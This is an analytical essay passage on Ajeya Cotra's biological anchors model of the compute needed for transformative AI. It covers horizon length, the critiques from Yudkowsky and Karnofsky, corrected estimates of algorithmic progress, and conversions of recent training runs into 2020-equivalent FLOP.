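If one of these assumptions fails, savings elsewhere could make up for it, which is roughly how Cotra handles the problem. She believes engineers could improve on evolution, but she keeps her median at 1e41, a choice she calls "an easy fudge", because she may have undercounted evolution's computation. She puts the chance that even this much would not be enough at 10 percent, and could understand someone putting it at 25 percent, but not at 50 or more.

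Her judgment seems reasonable as a forecast, but the existence of humans doesn't prove it. A more cautious calculation might use Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which multiply the total by about 36,000, and allow for six hard steps, which multiply it by another 2,000. The result is close to 1e49 FLOP, even assuming that the environment takes little compute to simulate. Simulating atoms would raise the total to at least 1e60 FLOP. The evolvability theorems can't narrow this range, because they describe which classes of behaviour selection can learn, not how much computation it took to produce one species.

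## Turning biological quantities into a training requirement

The lifetime total of about 1e24 FLOP and the evolutionary total of about 1e41 are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Cotra's 2020 model adds estimates between them of the compute needed to train a brain-sized neural network by existing methods. She weights each estimate and combines them all into one probability distribution for the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

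### The formula

Four of her six estimates come from one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words.
- H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience (in subjective seconds) it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.
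- P is the number of parameters.
- K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, where each data point is a stretch of experience of length H. K and α are constants that Cotra based on learning theory and measured scaling laws.

For F, Cotra starts from 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's, to get 1e16 FLOP/s. For P, she notes that existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and guesses that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. This gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She picks about 30, so a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP/s has about 3e14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain.

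In a worked example, she sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. A model with 3e14 parameters then needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 data points, roughly two per parameter. If the horizon is one second, training takes

1e16 × 1 × 6.5e14 = 6.5e30 FLOP,

or about 1e31. If the horizon is a year, which is 3.2e7 seconds, the model needs the same number of data points, but each one is now a year long. The total rises to about 2e38 FLOP, and the model has to live through 6.5e14 subjective years.

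The Chinchilla scaling law, which came out two years later, gives nearly the same answer for short horizons. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 tokens, so training it takes 6 × 3e14 × 6e15, or about 1e31, FLOP. But 6e15 tokens is 20 times the estimated stock of public human text, so data as well as computing power would be an obstacle to training such a model.

### Six anchors

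Cotra divides the possible horizons into short, medium and long ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. These three ranges and the genome, lifetime and evolution estimates make up her six "biological anchors". The medians and weights below come from the part of her report that derives them.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation of a brain from birth to age 32, before an adjustment | 1e28 | 5% |
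| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
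| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The medians come from simulations that vary all the inputs, so they differ from the formula's results for typical values. At 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, the formula gives 2e32 FLOP, twenty times the median in the table. In Epoch AI's summary, the short-horizon median is 1e32. Differences of this size matter little in a distribution that covers more than ten orders of magnitude.

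The lifetime anchor needs the largest correction. Cotra multiplies the brain's lifetime computation by about 1,000, partly because machines learn from much more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, and AlphaStar on 400,000 years of *StarCraft*. She also allows for what babies inherit, which a machine would have to acquire some other way.

This gives a median of 1e27 FLOP, which she then raises to 1e28. She argues that if 1e23 FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one. She rules out anything below 1e23 and discounts values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removes about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's. This adjustment is the closest thing in the model to a lower bound,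 but it is based on what companies had managed with the methods they knew, so it doesn't rule out better methods that need less compute.

The genome anchor keeps F at 1e16 but sets P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the genome, because evolution searched through genomes rather than wiring diagrams. Each parameter would then account for about 13 million operations per subjective second, far more than in any ordinary network, and Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a network. She finds it more plausible that most of the network learns from short experiences and that the genome's size indicates how many long experiences the network needs.

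She tests this anchor too. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if the genome's size determined the amount of training, a model a tenth as powerful as a mouse's brain should be able to learn to pick up new video games within an hour, after training that cost two or three million dollars. Nobody had built one by 2020, despite various attempts at this kind of learning. With the usual number of parameters for a network that size, the formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, so it was less surprising that nobody had tried. GPT-4's training later used about 2e25 FLOP, but it was trained to predict text, so it didn't test that estimate.

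The weights are judgments, and Cotra treats the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default. She gives an 80 percent chance that it, or something requiring less compute, would be enough, but could understand someone who put that chance at one in three. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 35 percent. Adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65 percent, so the median of the combined distribution falls in the medium-horizon range.

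### Reasons for long and short horizons

Moving the horizon from one second to a year multiplies the training requirement by about 30 million. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how quickly people learn. A model that could replace workers or researchers would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, and gradient descent is far less efficient than that. She thought researchers were unlikely to write a much better learning algorithm by hand and would probably have to train a model to learn well, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection did something similar over generations that typically lasted months or years, so it might take about as long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

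Developers may be able to avoid such long experiments, and she lists several ways:

- People can judge a model's actions immediately if they know which ones tend to work out well, much as parents reward a child for brushing her teeth.
- A long decision can be a chain of short steps. Developers can train a model on the steps, let it reason for a long time, and then train it to reach the same conclusions faster. DeepMind's Go programs learned in roughly this way.
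- Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any it has seen.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple. If a robot needs many short experiences to learn to walk and only a few long ones to learn which way to go, its average horizon will be short.

The average horizon depends strongly on how much of the training data has long horizons. In one of Cotra's illustrations, horizons increase by factors of ten from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. A fixed fraction of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on until the longest, which gets whatever is left. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

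### Testing the horizon assumption

The formula assumes that doubling the horizon doubles the experience a model needs. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a version of this assumption on a task where they could change the horizon alone. At each step, a network saw a handwritten digit, named it, and got a point if it was right. The digits were independent, so no answer affected later points. The training algorithm still credited each answer with the points from roughly h steps, starting with its own. The network therefore learned only from the result of its own answer when h was 1, but that result was mixed with hundreds of irrelevant ones when h was 256.

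Their theory predicts two kinds of noise in the training signal. One comes from the task itself and doesn't depend on h, while the other comes from misplaced credit and grows roughly in proportion to h. Since averaging over twice as many examples cancels a doubling of the noise, the network should need about

a + b × h

examples, where a and b depend on the network and the target accuracy. The number of steps needed to reach 99 percent accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks.

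Cotra's formula has no equivalent of a. If a is 99 and b is 1, a model needs 100 examples at h = 1 and 199 at h = 100, but multiplying the first figure by the horizon would give 10,000. So researchers who measure data requirements on short tasks and scale them up in proportion to the horizon may greatly overestimate what long tasks need.

Other results in the same paper are closer to her assumptions. To use compute efficiently, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times as long on the video game *Dota 2* as on digits with h = 1. Differences of several orders of magnitude between tasks are therefore realistic, although 2,000 is far below 30 million. Hilton and colleagues also found that the best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8. This corresponds to an α between 1.5 and 0.25, which includes Cotra's 0.8. The range is too wide to help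 much, because raising α by 0.1 at 3e14 parameters, with K fixed, multiplies the data requirement by 28. Hilton and colleagues also warn against taking their exponents literally.

The digit task also doesn't reflect that many long tasks are hard to learn because success is rare. Hilton and colleagues assume that useful feedback is always available and study only how hard it is to assign credit. Accounting for rare success could push the requirement back up.

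More recent work supports the idea that reinforcement learning scales predictably, at least over relatively small increases in compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fitted scaling laws in two simulated game environments and used them to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. Extrapolating from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to the long-horizon median of 1e38 would span more than 11 orders of magnitude.

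The training requirement depends on the training method as well as the task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole, which gives feedback in less than a second, with running a company, where feedback can take months or years. Taken at face value, the difference multiplies the training requirement by up to 1e8. But a machine, like a human manager, needn't learn everything from the company's eventual success or failure. It can start from a model that has already learned from text, or practise on progressively harder versions of the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents by adjusting the number of steps they may take to suit their current ability, instead of always allowing the maximum.

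The review concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, though its author calls this conclusion weak. He still thinks the amount of data probably grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the multiplier for the horizon is hard to determine. Measuring it takes careful experiments, and even OpenAI's researchers had made mistakes in measuring scaling laws. Guessing it from the nature of the task probably overestimates it. In a later comment, the author suggested keeping Cotra's broad range but leaning towards shorter horizons, because researchers had so often found ways to turn long-horizon tasks into short-horizon training.

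### Training horizons and task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 percent. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks could reliably measure.

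METR's figure measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's H measures how much experience each lesson takes during training. The two can differ greatly. GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next token, which gives feedback within a fraction of a subjective second, yet it could do some tasks that take people several minutes.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, conflates the two ideas. It argues that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor, because models that aren't yet AGI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But the short-horizon anchor assumes that short lessons are enough to train a model for much longer work. Models that learned mostly from short lessons and can work for hours are evidence for that assumption. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of their training consisted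 of long tasks, which the companies don't publish.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his early warnings about advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters. He starts with Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and predicted that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive as predicted.

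Yudkowsky argues that the compute needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders know. As their knowledge improves, the requirement falls until it meets the rising supply of compute. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster would need to know how fast knowledge is growing and how much compute an AI would take to build at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can't get either from the brain, because it shows only what evolution needed with its own methods.

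He uses energy to show what is wrong with comparing resources. Nobody thinks human-level AI should have arrived once computers could draw 20 watts, as the brain does, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing their computation looks reasonable only because we know less about how each of them computes. For example, a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do very many things at once. A computer can perform billions of steps one after another, which may allow methods that need much less computation.

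Yudkowsky argues that we can infer little about C(A) for another method, or about C*, from C(A) for large networks trained by gradient descent. He is right as a matter of logic. The brain enters Cotra's formula through F and P, and a method that needed a thousandth of the running compute and a thousandth of the parameters would have a far smaller total.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts much of the criticism of the report Cotra wrote there. He thinks transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one enormous training run that relies on brute-force trial and error. He also concedes that the model treats compute as the only major obstacle, and that gathering suitable data or setting up the right training tasks might be harder. A breakthrough could also make the calculation irrelevant.

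Karnofsky uses the model to set an upper limit on how long we should expect to wait for transformative AI. If brute force would work, then transformative AI should arrive by that route or a cheaper one once someone can afford it. He put the probability at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He didn't think the model should change the mind of anyone with independent reasons to expect AI sooner. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he writes that it offers no positive argument against short timelines.

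Yudkowsky and Karnofsky therefore agree that a better method might need much less compute, but they disagree about whether the known method would work at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. Karnofsky thought something close to GPT would probably be enough, given decades of further innovation.

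Evidence since then favours Karnofsky on this point. METR's figures have risen from a few minutes to at least 16 hours, which suggests that the method didn't stop improving at GPT-4's level. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so newer models don't test the original design on its own. Developers also haven't scaled these models to 3e14 parameters, as far as anyone outside the companies knows.

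Karnofsky interprets Cotra's results as a bound on how late transformative AI will arrive. In a passage that his reply quotes, she explains that her estimates of the probability of transformative AI might be too low because a route that needs less compute could turn up first. But after allowing for obstacles other than compute, she chose to treat them as "a rough central estimate". Karnofsky's interpretation is easier to defend, because an early arrival could make a central estimate wrong but wouldn't contradict a bound on how late it will happen.

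### Why the forecast came out late

To turn FLOP estimates into dates, Cotra also had to predict when someone could afford each amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run would eventually level off at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

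By 2026, many forecasters expected it much sooner. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective traces the difference mainly to algorithms. It relies on a 2025 assessment in which John Crox used data from Epoch AI to evaluate a related model by Tom Davidson. Effective compute combines growth in computation with improvements in how well algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox put the figure at 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6-fold growth in computation alone and a threefold improvement in algorithms. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 percent a year.

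Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress in her model because she thought gains on a narrow, well-defined test might not carry over to a transformative task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

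Over five years, an improvement of 30 percent a year compounds to a factor of about 4, 70 percent a year to about 14, and threefold a year to 243. Even without Cotra's reduction, the old measurement would have been far too low. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy problem and researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it, while the frontier still had a lot of room for progress.

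In a rough calculation, the assumed growth rate of effective compute shifts the date by about ten years. GPT-3's training took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020. If the requirement is 3e35 FLOP in 2020 terms, effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude. That takes about 22 years (until 2042) at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only about 12 years (until 2032) at 10.7-fold. The dates from more detailed models shift similarly. The median in Davidson's model moved from 2043 to 2030 when Crox entered the newer figures.

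With the anchors unchanged, the corrected model can therefore produce a forecast that many people now find reasonable. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour. It adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would give nearly the same date.

A critic on the web forum LessWrong replied that the method had failed. He argues that estimating how much compute human-level AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra had no reliable way to do it. Averaging helps when the estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing, but not when the process that produces them has little connection to reality. He sees a sign of this problem in the evolution anchor, most of which comes from nematodes. Even if absurdly high and low guesses cancel out, he argues, that gives us no more reason to trust the ones in the middle.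 He also thinks that the use of extra compute at run time, which sped up progress from about 2024, was the kind of new idea that Yudkowsky had said would upset such forecasts. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that this change was too small to explain the error.

The critic is right about averaging. Multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically gives an answer within a factor of about five of the true value, because the errors partly cancel. In Cotra's formula, the horizon alone ranges over nine orders of magnitude. But nobody has yet shown that her compute estimates, as opposed to her dates, are wrong. A corrected forecast of 2030 doesn't show that the estimates are right either, because 2030 hasn't come and agreement with current opinion doesn't test them.

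### Newer systems in 2020 terms

Comparing recent training runs directly with the anchors requires converting their compute into 2020 terms. Grok 4's training used about 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the preceding five years, each of those operations was equivalent to 3^5, or 243, operations in 2020, and the whole run was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If they improved sixfold a year, the factor is 7,776 and the equivalent is about 4e30 FLOP. The sixfold rate is an assumption, but according to the retrospective, measured rates vary by a factor of ten depending on how hard the task is. The table also includes a conversion of GPT-6 Astra's run, based on 1e27 FLOP and the 6.2 years to September 2026.

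| Improvement in algorithms per year | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (roughly Cotra's assumption) | 2e27 | 5e27 |
| Threefold | 1e29 | 9e29 |
| Sixfold | 4e30 | 7e31 |

With threefold or sixfold progress, both runs are well above the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP. Cotra's transformative model would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, and nothing like that had happened by late 2026. Unless the effects are delayed, this counts against the lower half of the lifetime anchor's distribution. The upper half remains plausible because Cotra gave that anchor a long tail of higher values. These runs also don't refute Byrnes's view that about 1e24 FLOP could be enough for a brain-like learner, since they didn't use a brain-like algorithm.

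Whether anyone has reached the short-horizon anchor depends on the rate of progress. Astra's run is about a tenth of the anchor's median of 1e31 if the rate is threefold, and seven times the median if it is sixfold. These systems' known abilities fit the idea behind the anchor fairly well, since training on short tasks has turned out to support long ones. But if the sixfold rate is right and Astra isn't transformative, the anchor's median was too low.

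The genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors are all out of reach at either rate, so a disappointing system today is no evidence that those amounts would be too little, though a successful one would show that they are more than is needed. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, and we count that as success, then the medium-horizon median of 3e34 was too high by a factor of about 400 to 30,000.

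These conversions compare efficiency and don't describe runs anyone could have carried out in 2020. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e29 FLOP needs about 6e14 tokens, twice the estimated stock of public text. Some newer algorithms may also do things older ones couldn't do with any amount of compute, in which case no conversion factor exists.

Model size allows another comparison, which doesn't depend on the rate of progress. For a budget of 1e27 FLOP, the 20-to-1 ratio gives a model with about 2.9e12 parameters, which needs about 2e13 FLOP/s to write at human speed. With those values and a horizon of one second, Cotra's formula gives about 3e26 FLOP for training, within a factor of four of the estimate for Astra. So the formula works reasonably well for models of the size that companies can now afford. But such a model has about 1/100 of the parameters Cotra expected a transformative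 model to need, and takes about 1/500 of the compute to run. If current models are anywhere near that size, a network doesn't have to be as large as a brain to do many tasks that take people hours, though it is still unknown whether the rest of human work requires one that large.
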